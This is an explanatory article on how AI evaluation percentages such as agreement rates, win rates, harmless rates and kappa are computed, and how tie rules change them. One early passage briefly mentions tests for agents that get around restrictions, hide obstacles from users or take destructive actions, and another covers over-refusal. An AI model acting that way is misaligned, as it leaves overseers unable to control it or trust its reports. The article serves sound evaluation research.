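# What "percent alignment with human preferences" measures in AI model evaluations

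## What can "95% aligned with human preferences" mean?

Large language models are programs that generate the replies of assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. People compare or grade the models' answers, and developers use these judgments to train the models further. Developers and researchers also use such judgments to test finished models, and they usually publish the result as a percentage. This percentage is often described as "alignment with human preferences", a phrase that can refer to at least four different quantities. One of them can be 95% and another 60% on the same test.

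"Alignment" can also mean, more broadly, whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The tests in OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* check this, including whether agents get around explicit restrictions, hide obstacles from users or take destructive actions. OpenAI scores the responses against defined criteria, so nobody has to prefer one answer to another. The percentages discussed here are narrower because each is based, or is said to be based, on what people think of a model's answers.

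### From two answers to a label

The basic unit of data is the preference pair, which consists of one prompt, two responses and someone's judgment of which response is better. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai et al., 2021), an early account from the AI company Anthropic, shows the interface the company used. A person asked the model for help with a text-based task, saw two responses and chose one, typically under instructions to pick the more helpful and honest response. Anthropic used the same interface to compare models and to collect feedback for training.

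A rater is the person who chooses, and a rater pool is the group from which a project recruits its raters. Pools differ a lot. Anthropic engages crowdworkers through outside platforms for "preference selection", according to the *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1. For *GDPval*, a benchmark of professional work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI hired people from the occupation that each task came from.

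Measuring a match with human preferences requires a reference label, which is the verdict treated as correct. It can be one rater's choice, a majority vote or a unanimous vote. Evaluators usually collect three to five ratings per item and take the majority, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*. Some test sets include labels from language models. In the pairwise benchmarks used for *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), the "correct" response is the one that humans or GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, preferred. Where GPT-4 supplied the label, a high score means agreement with GPT-4.

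Human verdicts are slow and expensive. On the GDPval tasks, an expert took more than an hour on average to make a single comparison. Researchers therefore build automatic substitutes. A reward model gives each response a score, and is trained on preference pairs to score the chosen response higher than the rejected one. Developers use reward models mainly to train other models, and sometimes to evaluate them. A judge is whatever gives the verdict being tested or used. It is now usually a general language model prompted to compare two responses or grade one. The test set is the set of prompts and responses used to compute a percentage.

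Raters and judges also need criteria. Askell and colleagues proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. On their account, a helpful assistant makes a clear, concise attempt at the task, asks for missing details and redirects ill-informed requests. A harmless one avoids offensive or discriminatory replies and politely refuses to help with dangerous tasks such as building a bomb. Askell and colleagues considered all these criteria at least somewhat subjective and expected people and cultures to differ over what is harmful.

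They also expected the criteria to conflict. For the bomb request, a rater comparing a reply that gives instructions with one that refuses might choose the instructions if asked which is more helpful, and the refusal if asked which is less harmful. A percentage computed from such labels therefore depends on the wording of the question as well as on the people who answered it.

### Agreement, wins, harmlessness and rankings

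The formulas are short. Each gives a fraction, which the author of a report multiplies by 100.

| Quantity | Formula | What it is a property of |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | items on which the judge's verdict matches the reference label ÷ all items | the judge or reward model |
| Win rate | prompts on which raters prefer model A's response to model B's ÷ all prompts | model A against that rival |
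| Harmless rate | responses that raters or a judge find not harmful ÷ all responses | the model alone |
| Ranking agreement | pairs of models that the judge and people put in the same order ÷ all pairs of models | the benchmark |

Researchers call the agreement rate "accuracy" when one of the two verdicts is the reference label. A reward model's verdict counts as a match when it gives the higher score to the response people chose. The treatment of ties and chance agreement can change the rate substantially. The rate describes the judge, so different judges can have different rates on the same answers and labels. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three experts assessed each of 100 samples, and their majority verdict served as the reference label. GPT-5-Thinking matched that majority 75.3% of the time and Claude-4-Sonnet 50.0% of the time. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026)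 points out that benchmarks of this type test only the verdict and don't examine the computation behind it.

Sometimes the judge is the assistant itself. Askell and colleagues measured how often the models they hoped to align chose the better of two responses in a set of examples on helpfulness, honesty and harm. The result is an agreement rate, but a model that can pick the better of two finished answers will not necessarily write the better answer itself. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* later used the set as one of its eight pairwise benchmarks for testing judges, which fits the formula more naturally.

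A win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge picks one model's output over another's, and the judge can itself be a language model. AlpacaEval, a benchmark from 2023, uses a powerful language model to compare a model's outputs with those of a reference model (Liu, Zhang et al., *SeaExam and SeaBench*, 2025). A later version adjusts for length because judges tended to pick longer outputs. Since no person compares the outputs in such a benchmark, the result reflects human preferences only to the extent that the judge's choices resemble people's.

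For the harmless rate, raters or a judge assess each response by itself instead of comparing it with a rival. They need a standard for what counts as harmful, usually a written policy.

Ranking agreement measures how closely a judge's ordering of whole models matches one based on human votes. A researcher derives the judge's ordering from its verdicts on many pairs of responses. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) does this with a statistical model that estimates the strength of each competing model and the reliability of each judge, so that verdicts from unreliable judges count for less. The simplest way to compare two rankings is to calculate the share of model pairs that appear in the same order in both. Many papers instead give a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is not a percentage, although people summarizing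 a paper can easily turn a correlation of 0.95 into "95%". Because the result depends on the combination of judge, prompts and models, it is best treated as a property of the benchmark.

### One test with 200 prompts

These figures can differ widely. In an invented example, a team runs a new model and an old one on 200 prompts and shows each pair of answers to a rater.

The rater prefers the new model's answer on 120 prompts, so the win rate is 120 ÷ 200 = 60%. People then read the new model's 200 answers one by one and call 190 of them harmless, which is 95%. The team gives the same 200 pairs to a judge, which makes the same choice as the rater 150 times, an agreement rate of 75%. The team then uses this judge to build a leaderboard of five models. Five models form ten pairs, and the leaderboard orders nine of those pairs as people would, so ranking agreement is 90%.

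The team could report 60%, 75%, 90% or 95% "alignment with human preferences", and each figure would come from a real calculation. The 95% comes from the only one of the four calculations that involved no comparisons.

Each figure responds to a different change. Replacing the old model with a weaker one should raise the win rate without changing the 190 harmless answers. Having stricter people grade harm would lower the 95% without affecting the 60%. Using a different judge would change the agreement rate and perhaps the leaderboard, but not the rater's 120 choices.

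The agreement rate does not determine the judge's win rate for the new model. With 75% agreement, that win rate could be anywhere from 35% to 85%. The judge and the rater disagree on 50 prompts. If the rater chose the new model on all 50, the judge gives it 70 wins instead of the rater's 120, or 35%. If the rater chose the old model on all 50, the judge gives the new one 170 wins, or 85%. If the disagreements split evenly, they cancel out and the judge's win rate is 60%, the same as the rater's. This kind of cancellation is one reason why a judge's rankings of models tend to match human rankings better than its individual verdicts match human verdicts.

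The leaderboard's 90% doesn't show where the ranking is wrong. If only one pair of models is out of order, the two must be neighbours in the ranking. Hardly anyone would notice a swap between fourth and fifth, but a swap between first and second would give the leaderboard the wrong winner.

### What some published figures report

Liu and colleagues built SeaBench, a set of everyday questions in Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. To check its judgments, they collected 600 human votes per language, covering 100 questions, three pairs of models per question and two conversational turns each. GPT-4o graded every response from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the higher-graded response as GPT-4o's choice if the gap was more than one point, and recorded a tie otherwise. GPT-4o's choices matched the human votes 91.3% of the time without ties and 64.9% with them,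 and the researchers concluded that its judgments "align well with human preferences".

This figure measures how often GPT-4o, acting as a judge, agreed with the preferences of one professional linguist per language. It doesn't show that the models GPT-4o graded gave good answers. In the same paper, GPT-4o gave the nine models an average of 5.02 out of 10 on SeaBench's safety questions, which test whether a model avoids harmful replies.

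GDPval reports two of these quantities. Patwardhan and colleagues had models and human professionals complete the same 220 tasks, producing work such as documents and spreadsheets. Experts then ranked the results without being told who had made them. The best of the seven models, Claude Opus 4.1, did as well as or better than the human professional in 47.6% of cases. This is a win rate that includes ties and compares the model with a person instead of another model, so 50% would mean rough parity with an experienced professional. The same team also trained an automated grader, whose choices matched the experts' 66% of the time, while the experts matched one another 71% of the time. The 66% measures the grader's agreement with experts, not the quality of the models' work, so the figure to compare it with is the experts' 71%.

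A model's harmless rate can depend on the instructions it is given, as the September 2026 figures for Claude Fable 5.1 show. Anthropic ran the model on harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages and measured the share of prompts on which the response "did not facilitate the requested harm". The rate was 94.67% through developer access with no added instructions, and 99.53% on the consumer site claude.ai, where a system prompt (standing instructions from the company) precedes every conversation. Both configurations use the same underlying model, so the added instructions raised the rate by almost five percentage points. "The model alone" in the table above therefore has to mean the model together with whatever instructions surround it.

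Neither figure measures which answer users would like best. Anthropic separately reports how often the model wrongly refused harmless requests, which was 0% of the time without the system prompt and 0.34% with it. Newer models don't always score higher. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports a slightly lower harmless rate for that model than for its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances.

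Some published percentages fit none of the four formulas. Pearl (2026), a company that sells AI services combined with human expertise, announced in May that OpenAI's GPT 5.5 led its leaderboard with 72.7% "expert alignment". Pearl gave 25 models about 510 questions on business, health, law, pets and technology. Credentialed experts answered the same questions, and the models' responses were graded from 1 to 5 for correctness, completeness, prioritization and professional judgment. Pearl reported that the top systems aligned with licensed professionals "only about 70% of the time", which sounds like a count of matches.

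Pearl's 72.7% comes from rubric grades, but the announcement doesn't explain how they were converted to a percentage. If 72.7% is the average grade divided by five, the average was about 3.6. If Pearl set a grade of 1 to zero and a grade of 5 to 100%, the average was about 3.9. The figure could also be the share of answers above some pass mark, in which case it doesn't tell us the average grade. An agreement rate needs two verdicts on the same item, and the announcement describes only one grade for each answer. Pearl may well have measured something useful about professional quality, though, and its scores vary widely, from 80.9% for the best model in business to around 20% for some models in law and health.

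## How is an agreement rate computed?

An agreement rate is the number of pairs on which the judge's verdict matches the human's, divided by the number of pairs. Evaluators must decide what to record as the judge's verdict and what to do with pairs that the judge or the human called a tie. Those decisions can change the rate by more than 20 percentage points.

Many researchers have borrowed their procedure from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-turn questions on subjects such as writing, mathematics and coding. For the study, 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared answers from six models. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The study's main AI judge was GPT-4, and researchers have kept using the method after moving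 on from that model.

### Getting a verdict from the judge

The judge receives the prompt and both responses, and names the better response or declares a tie. It then receives the same pair in the opposite order, because language models tend to favour a response for its position. Zheng and colleagues gave a response the win only if the judge preferred it in both orders. If the verdict flipped, they recorded a tie. They also describe showing each pair only once, in a random order, which halves the number of judgements. The effect of position then averages out over a large test set, although it may still make any single verdict wrong.

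Recording a flip as a tie is sensible, but it doesn't distinguish a judge that thinks the responses are equally good from one that picked whichever came first both times. Flips are common when the responses are close. When GPT-4 judged pairs of answers that the same model had written to the same question, its verdict was consistent only 65% of the time. A judge that always picks the first response would have every pair recorded as a tie. If people had called 20% of the pairs ties, this judge would agree with them 20% of the time without having compared any responses. A researcher could also count flips as errors or exclude those pairs, and each method would give a different percentage.

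When a judge grades each response separately, there is no response order to swap. The researcher instead has to decide how far apart two grades must be for one response to win. Liu and colleagues say they chose the one-point margin in SeaBench, the Southeast Asian benchmark, to get a more balanced distribution of labels.

A language model judge can also give different verdicts on the same prompt from one run to the next. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three judges three times each on MT-Bench with identical settings. The most consistent judge, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the examples. On a different task, spotting factual errors in summaries, the majority verdict of three runs matched human labels better than a single run did, by 1.2 to 2.5 points depending on the judge. Switching off the randomness made the verdicts repeatable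 but slightly less accurate. An agreement rate from one run is therefore a sample from the range of rates that the same judge and test set could produce.

### Comparing it with the human verdict

When a question has several human votes, Zheng and colleagues define agreement as the probability that the judge matches a randomly chosen rater. If two raters picked A and one picked B, a judge that picks A scores two thirds on that question. Zheng and colleagues also computed agreement with the majority, counting an even split among raters as half a point for the judge.

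The agreement rate is the number of matches, including partial matches if the researcher allows them, divided by the number of pairs. Both numbers depend on how the researcher treats ties. The following invented example has 100 pairs, one human verdict for each, and a judge that may also declare a tie.

| | Judge: A | Judge: B | Judge: tie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human: A** | 30 | 4 | 6 | 40 |
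| **Human: B** | 4 | 28 | 8 | 40 |
| **Human: tie** | 6 | 6 | 8 | 20 |
| **Total** | 40 | 38 | 22 | 100 |

If ties count like any other verdict, the matches on the diagonal add up to 30 + 28 + 8 = 66, so agreement is 66%.

This is arguably too harsh, since a verdict of "tie" when the person chose "A" is less wrong than a verdict of "B". Exactly one side chose a tie on 26 pairs (6 + 8 + 6 + 6), so giving half a point for each adds 13 points and raises agreement to 79%. The weakness of half credit is that the judge that always picks the first response, and so ties on everything, would now score 60%, with 20 points from the human ties and 40 from the other 80 pairs.

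The third option is to drop every pair that either the judge or the human called a tie. This leaves 66 pairs, and they agree on 58 of them, or 88%.

So the judge scores 66%, 79% or 88% on the same 100 pairs, depending on the rule. A fourth rule, which drops only the pairs that the human called a tie and counts the judge's other ties as errors, gives 58 out of 80, or 72.5%. All four figures are calculated correctly, but they measure different things. The 88% is the narrowest measure, because it covers only how often the judge and the human pick the same winner when both of them pick one.

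### Ties in published results

On the first turn of MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 and the human raters agreed on 66% of 1,343 votes when ties counted, and on 85% of 859 votes when ties were excluded. The percentages were the same on the second turn, with slightly different numbers of votes. The paper's well-known claim that GPT-4 reaches "over 80% agreement" with people is based on the rate without ties.

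Some of that increase comes from better odds of guessing correctly, since a judge that picks at random is right a third of the time with three possible verdicts and half the time with two. Agreement between two human raters rose by a similar amount, from 63% to 81% on the first turn, so GPT-4 compares with people in roughly the same way under either rule. But 85% can't be compared with another study's 66% unless both studies treated ties the same way.

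Chatbot Arena shows a less obvious problem, because there three judges faced the same sample of about 3,000 votes.

| Judge | Agreement with ties | Agreement without ties | Votes left without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64% | 87% | 1,944 of 3,066 |
| GPT-3.5 | 54% | 83% | 1,567 of 3,061 |
| Claude | 53% | 84% | 1,475 of 3,062 |

GPT-4 leads the other two judges by at least ten points with ties, but by only three or four without them. Zheng and colleagues explain that GPT-4 names a winner more often and flips less, while the other models also do well when they name a winner. The three figures without ties therefore come from three different sets of votes, and each judge's own verdicts helped determine its set. For example, a judge that flips on close pairs is not scored on those pairs. Multiplying the last two columns gives the share of all votes in which each judge named the same winner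 as the visitor, which is about 55% for GPT-4, 42% for GPT-3.5 and 40% for Claude.

A more cautious judge gives a more extreme example on the 100 invented pairs. Of the 40 pairs on which the human chose A, it chooses A on 20, B on 1 and calls 19 ties. Of the 40 on which the human chose B, it chooses B on 18, A on 1 and calls 21 ties. Of the 20 the human called ties, it chooses A on 3, B on 3 and calls 14 ties.

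| Rule | Original judge | Cautious judge |
|---|---|---|
| Ties count as a verdict | 66% | 52% |
| Half credit for one-sided ties | 79% | 75% |
| Only human ties dropped | 72.5% | 47.5% |
| All ties dropped | 88% | 95% |

The cautious judge scores worse under three of the rules and better under the fourth. Its 95% is 38 matches out of 40, and the figure alone doesn't show that 60 pairs were left out. Whether it is the worse judge depends on how it is used. It rarely picks a winner but is nearly always right when it does, so it could be very useful if a person reviews every pair it calls a tie, and much less useful if it has to decide all 100 pairs alone.

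Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, point out that removing awkward verdicts changes the quantity being estimated, although researchers tend to treat it as cleaning the data. Agreement on the remaining pairs equals agreement on all pairs only under strong assumptions, roughly that the removed pairs would have had the same agreement rate as the rest. In their example, a judge may say it cannot assess an answer. From one table of 100 judgments, they get 71% agreement by excluding those verdicts, 70% by counting them as negative and 60% by keeping them as a third category.

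Ties are in one respect more awkward than refusals to judge. Someone who declines to judge might have had a correct verdict to give, but when two responses really are equally good, there is no winner to identify. Dropping tied pairs is therefore defensible when measuring whether the judge can tell which response is better, but it leaves open whether the judge can tell when neither is.

SeaBench has the widest gap of the three, with GPT-4o's agreement rate falling from 91.3% to 64.9% when ties are counted. Liu and colleagues tested five other judges on the same votes. With ties, the six judges ranged from 50.6% (Claude 3 Haiku) to 64.9% (GPT-4o). Dropping ties narrowed the range to between 88.5% and 92.2% and changed the order. Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced GPT-4o in first place, and the smaller GPT-4o mini went from 4.5 points behind GPT-4o to 0.1 points ahead.

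When a paper reports only the agreement rates with and without ties, a reader can still work out the minimum share of votes that the second rate excludes. Every match counted in the second rate is also counted in the first, so the share of votes kept cannot exceed the first rate divided by the second. For GPT-4o on SeaBench, that limit is 64.9 ÷ 91.3, or about 71%, so the 91.3% rate excludes at least 29% of the votes. For Claude 3 Haiku, the excluded share is at least 43%. The true shares are probably larger, because the limit assumes that the judge and the raters never agreed on a tie. On MT-Bench, the same division gives a limit of 78%, while the share actually kept was 64%.

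SeaBench's one-point margin probably affects its agreement rate too. If Liu and colleagues had required a gap of more than two points, more pairs would have counted as ties, and the remaining pairs would have had larger differences in grade. Agreement excluding ties would then most likely have been higher, even with the same judge.

### Agreement by chance

Two people who label things at random will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts this chance agreement:

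kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the raw rate. Expected agreement is calculated by multiplying, for each label, the share of items to which the human gave it by the share to which the judge gave it, then adding up the results. Kappa is 1 if the human and the judge always agree, 0 if they agree exactly as often as these shares would produce by chance, and negative if they agree less often.

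In the table of 100 pairs, the human chose A, B and tie on 40%, 40% and 20% of the pairs, and the judge on 40%, 38% and 22%. The agreement expected by chance is 0.40 × 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.38 + 0.20 × 0.22 = 0.356. Observed agreement is 0.66, so kappa is (0.66 − 0.356) ÷ (1 − 0.356), or 0.47, which means the judge's agreement with the human is a little under halfway from chance to perfect.

Kappa also depends on how ties are handled, so a reader needs to know the tie rule for a kappa as much as for a percentage. On the 66 pairs without ties, expected agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.76, so dropping ties raises kappa even more than it raises the raw rate. On all 100 pairs, the cautious judge's kappa is only 0.32, which is at least lower than the original judge's.

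Kappa detects agreement that comes from one label being very common. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) avoids this imbalance by design. The benchmark tests whether an assistant applies a remembered user preference only when it should, and each item contains one situation in which the preference should guide the answer and one in which it shouldn't. The two labels are therefore equally common, and expected agreement is about 50%. Two annotators checked 200 items and agreed 99.25% of the time, with a kappa of 0.985, which matches (0.9925 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50. If each annotator judged both situations in every item, they made 400 judgments each and disagreed on three.

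Now suppose two raters mark 400 replies from a well-behaved assistant as harmful or not harmful, and they also disagree on three. One rater marks two replies as harmful, and the other marks a different one. They agree that the remaining 397 are not harmful, so observed agreement is again 99.25%. But one rater chose "not harmful" 99.5% of the time and the other 99.75%, so expected agreement is also about 99.25%, and kappa is −0.003.

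Statisticians call very high agreement with a kappa near zero the kappa paradox. Here, the two raters never agreed that any particular reply was harmful. Their 99.25% agreement shows that both consider harmful replies rare, but it is no evidence that they can recognise the same ones. Haldar and Hockenmaier give a milder example, in which two raters choose between two labels and both use the same one 95% of the time. They would agree on 90.5% of items by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance.

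The paradox matters less for preference pairs shown in random order, because A and B each win about half the time. It matters a lot for judgments of whether a reply is harmful, where one label can easily make up nearly all of the data.

### Accuracy of 0.83 and an alpha of 0.48

Haldar and Hockenmaier argue that researchers should prefer chance-corrected measures in general, and they offer MT-Bench as evidence. On 761 examples with at least two human votes, they found that the human raters had an accuracy of 0.827 and a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.478. Alpha is related to kappa and works with any number of raters. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and it can treat some disagreements as worse than others. Haldar and Hockenmaier counted a vote for A and a vote for B as a larger disagreement than a vote for A and a vote for a tie.

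They attribute the gap between the two figures to chance agreement, which accuracy ignores. That is probably only part of the explanation, because their accuracy measures agreement with the majority human vote, while alpha measures agreement among the raters. A rater's own vote can be part of the majority, which makes a match more likely. In the earlier results from Zheng and colleagues, with ties included, a rater on MT-Bench matched the majority 81% of the time on the first turn and 83% on the second, but matched another individual rater only 63% and 67% of the time.

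The fall from 0.83 to 0.48 thus seems to have two stages. Measuring agreement with a single rater instead of the majority lowers it to about 65%, and correcting for chance lowers it further. If the three verdicts were equally common, 65% agreement would give a kappa of 0.475, very close to the reported alpha. Some of that closeness may be luck, since alpha weights disagreements differently and the verdicts may not have been equally common. Still, the choice of reference label appears to account for about as much of the gap as the correction for chance.

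The correction also did not change how the four language models ranked as judges on this test set. Qwen 3 had the highest accuracy (0.719) and the highest alpha (0.426), followed on both measures by GPT-4 (0.671 and 0.396), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1. Alpha is more useful as a warning against reading too much into the accuracy figures, because 0.719 sounds much more reliable than 0.426.

### Should kappa depend on how common the labels are?

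Critics of kappa object that it depends on the make-up of the test set as well as the quality of the judge. Suppose a judge correctly labels 90% of harmful replies and 90% of harmless ones. If half of 1,000 replies are harmful, its accuracy is 90% and its kappa is 0.80. If only 50 of them are harmful, its accuracy is still 90%, but its kappa drops to 0.43. The lower kappa seems unfair because the judge's error rates are the same in both cases.

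The judge is less useful on the second test set, but its accuracy doesn't reflect this. It flags 45 of the 50 harmful replies, but also 95 harmless ones, so only about a third of its flags are right, compared with 90% in the balanced set. A judge that ignored the content and called every reply harmless would have a higher accuracy on this test set, 95%, although its kappa would be 0. Raw agreement also depends on how common each label is.

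I think the reply works for comparing two judges on one test set, but the objection still holds for comparisons between test sets. The same judge may have a kappa of 0.43 on one test set and 0.80 on another.

For preference pairs, kappa depends on how the labels are defined. Suppose the human and the judge each prefer the new model's answer to the old model's on 90 of 100 pairs, and they agree with each other on 90 pairs. If the labels are "new" and "old", expected agreement is 82% and kappa is 0.44. If the same verdicts are labeled A and B, with the order shuffled so that each model appears first half the time, expected agreement is about 50% and kappa is 0.80. The lower kappa compares the judge with one that picks the new model 90% of the time without reading the answers, which is the more demanding comparison when one model is clearly stronger.

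Rao and Callison-Burch recommend reporting kappa alongside accuracy, together with the full table of verdicts. The table shows whether a judge misses harmful replies or flags too many, which neither number does. If the table includes ties, a reader can also use it to recompute the agreement rate under a different tie rule.

### What researchers actually report

Rao and Callison-Burch reviewed 24 papers on language-model judges and related evaluators to see how researchers handle these choices. Eleven of the papers mainly concern grades and seven concern pairwise comparisons. The rest cover yes-or-no criteria, panels of judges or a mixture of labels. The choice of measure mostly followed the type of verdict. Papers on grades tended to report correlations, often several, while papers on pairwise or yes-or-no verdicts reported accuracy, agreement, win rates or kappa.

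Papers varied much more in how they treated ties, refusals and unusable outputs. Some excluded them, and others counted them as one of the valid labels. The papers almost never presented this as a deliberate choice. MT-Bench is one of the better cases, since Zheng and colleagues published the agreement rate both ways, with the number of votes behind each.

Rao and Callison-Burch also warn against treating equivalent statistics as separate evidence. When every verdict is yes or no, Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's correlations, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient are always equal, so a paper that lists several of them has only one piece of evidence. The mathematics is right, but their survey suggests that the mistake is uncommon. The papers with several correlations were mostly about grades, where the coefficients can differ, and Rao and Callison-Burch report finding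 no redundant coefficients in several of the pairwise papers. Unstated tie rules seem to be the more widespread problem. The 24 papers surveyed are not a random sample, and many date from 2023 and 2024, so the survey can't show how common either practice is today.

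## Why do harmlessness percentages behave differently from helpfulness percentages?

Helpfulness percentages usually come from comparisons between two answers, while harmlessness percentages often come from yes-or-no labels on single answers. The safer a model is, the more of its answers get the same label. Refusals add to the difference because they usually count as harmless even when they help nobody.

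### How people label help and harm

Anthropic collected both kinds of judgment for a dataset that researchers were still using in 2026. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes two tasks in which crowdworkers used the company's two-response interface throughout a conversation. On the helpfulness task, they chose the more helpful and honest response. On the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour (known as red-teaming), for example by asking for help planning a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful response. Anthropic mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

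In both tasks, workers compared two responses and indicated how strongly they preferred the one they chose. Bai and colleagues dropped every comparison with the weakest preference, so the dataset has no ties. A comparison shows which response is worse, but not whether either is acceptable. If one response gives a full plan for the robbery and the other gives half a plan, the half plan is "less harmful", and a reward model that scores it higher counts as correct.

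Because workers were asked to choose the more harmful response, their choices steered each conversation toward worse behaviour. The data therefore showed what a model should avoid but very little about what a good reply to a dangerous request looks like. Bai and colleagues advised others to have people choose the better response instead. They had also noticed that workers sometimes got confused when asked to provoke harm while picking the least harmful reply.

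*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) is about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training models on people's preferences. Its raters first labelled each response separately, and could call it safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, financial crime and privacy violation. They then compared pairs of responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

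The paper's example is similar to the bomb request described earlier. When someone asks how to become a serial killer, a well-organized answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness, but only the refusal is labeled "safe".

A single model's percentage can change with the form of the question. Dai and colleagues trained a "cost model" that gives each response a harm score, where a higher score means more harmful and a score above zero means unsafe. On data from all three rounds of training, the cost model agreed with people about which of two responses was more harmful 70.44% of the time, and about whether a response was unsafe 85.83% of the time.

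Comparisons are probably harder because both responses can be safe, or both unsafe, and then they differ only in degree. A yes-or-no label just requires judging whether one response is safe. If one label was much more common than the other, that could also explain part of the gap.

### Why did two questions produce more agreement than one?

The raters for Safe RLHF agreed with one another 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. When Dai and colleagues instead asked for one overall preference, agreement fell to 61.65%. In their own spot checks, the researchers approved at least 90% of the separate helpfulness and safety labels, but less than 80% of the overall preferences.

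The likely reason is that an overall preference requires each rater to weigh safety against helpfulness, and raters who agree on everything else can still weigh them differently. Suppose raters judge 100 pairs of responses and always agree on which response is more helpful and which is more harmful. On 60 pairs, one response is both more helpful and less harmful, so the raters also agree on which is better overall. On the other 40, the more helpful response is also the more harmful one. If half of all raters put safety first and half put helpfulness first, two raters picked at random will agree on about 20 of those 40 pairs. They will therefore agree on about 80% of pairs overall, even though they agree on 100% for each separate question.

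When helpfulness and safety are separate questions, whoever combines the two results still has to decide how much risk a given amount of help is worth. The gain in agreement was also modest. If all three rates refer to two-way choices without ties, where chance agreement is about 50%, they correspond to kappas of roughly 0.38 for helpfulness, 0.33 for safety and 0.23 for the overall preference.

### When almost every answer is harmless

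Safety training makes harmful answers rarer, so a judge with no skill can agree with people more often. Crowdworkers flagged 53.08% of responses as harmful from Alpaca-7B, Dai and colleagues' starting model, and 2.45% after three rounds of training. A judge that called every response harmless would have agreed with the crowdworkers 46.92% of the time before training and 97.55% afterwards.

In the earlier invented test set, 50 of 1,000 responses are harmful. A judge that calls everything harmless agrees with people 95% of the time but finds none of the harmful responses. A selective judge correctly flags 30 of the 50 harmful responses and wrongly flags 30 harmless ones. It also agrees with people 95% of the time, because it is right about 30 harmful and 920 harmless responses, or 950 of the 1,000.

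Kappa separates the two judges. It is 0 for the first and 0.52 for the selective judge, whose expected agreement is 89.6%.

Two simpler measures show what kinds of mistakes a judge makes. Recall on the harmful class is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags. Precision is the share of flagged responses that people consider harmful. The table adds a strict judge, the earlier one that correctly labels 90% of harmful responses and 90% of harmless ones.

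| Judge | Harmful found | False alarms | Agreement | Kappa | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls everything harmless | 0 of 50 | 0 | 95% | 0 | 0% | undefined |
| Selective | 30 of 50 | 30 | 95% | 0.52 | 60% | 50% |
| Strict | 45 of 50 | 95 | 90% | 0.43 | 90% | 32% |

The strict judge has the lowest agreement and a lower kappa than the selective judge, but it misses only 5 harmful responses, compared with the selective judge's 20. If a person reviews everything the judge flags, the strict judge is probably the best of the three, since reading 95 extra responses is better than letting 15 more harmful ones through. The 95 false alarms are a bigger problem if the judge blocks responses automatically.

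A judge can also produce a nearly correct harmless rate without being good at finding harm. The selective judge flags 60 responses, so it would report a harmless rate of 94%, close to the 95% people would report, because its 20 misses and 30 false alarms mostly cancel out. The strict judge would report 86%.

### Six judges and six safety criteria

Raw and chance-corrected agreement diverged in a May 2026 comparison of six language models as safety judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues reported the comparison in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*.

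The researchers used 300 prompts that asked for advice in regulated fields or for automated decisions, such as estimating a credit score. Another 56 prompts concerned violence, crime, self-harm and similar subjects. GPT-4o mini wrote all the responses. Each judge answered six yes-or-no questions about every response: whether it refused, was safe, was helpful, explained itself, gave warnings and took account of the user's culture. The study has no human labels, so it can measure the judges' consistency but not their accuracy.

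The table gives the results for the English responses. Alpha is Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance.

| Criterion | Advice: raw agreement | Advice: alpha | Violence: raw agreement | Violence: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 99.8% | 0.40 | 95.5% | 0.90 |
| Helpfulness | 90.1% | 0.19 | 90.2% | 0.78 |
| Safety | 73.8% | −0.04 | 92.0% | 0.60 |
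| Warnings | 82.2% | 0.13 | 80.6% | 0.52 |
| Explanation | 77.1% | 0.54 | 77.2% | 0.52 |
| Cultural sensitivity | 85.4% | 0.19 | 53.8% | 0.03 |

Raw agreement on helpfulness was about 90% for both sets of prompts, but alpha was 0.19 for the advice prompts and 0.78 for the violence prompts. On refusal, the set with higher raw agreement had lower alpha. GPT-4o mini rarely refused the advice prompts, so the judges could agree almost perfectly by answering "no" every time.

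The safety result on the advice prompts has a different cause. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of these responses unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice in regulated fields, while the other judges were much more lenient. The judges seem to disagree about what counts as safe, as many people probably would, and averaging the six verdicts wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

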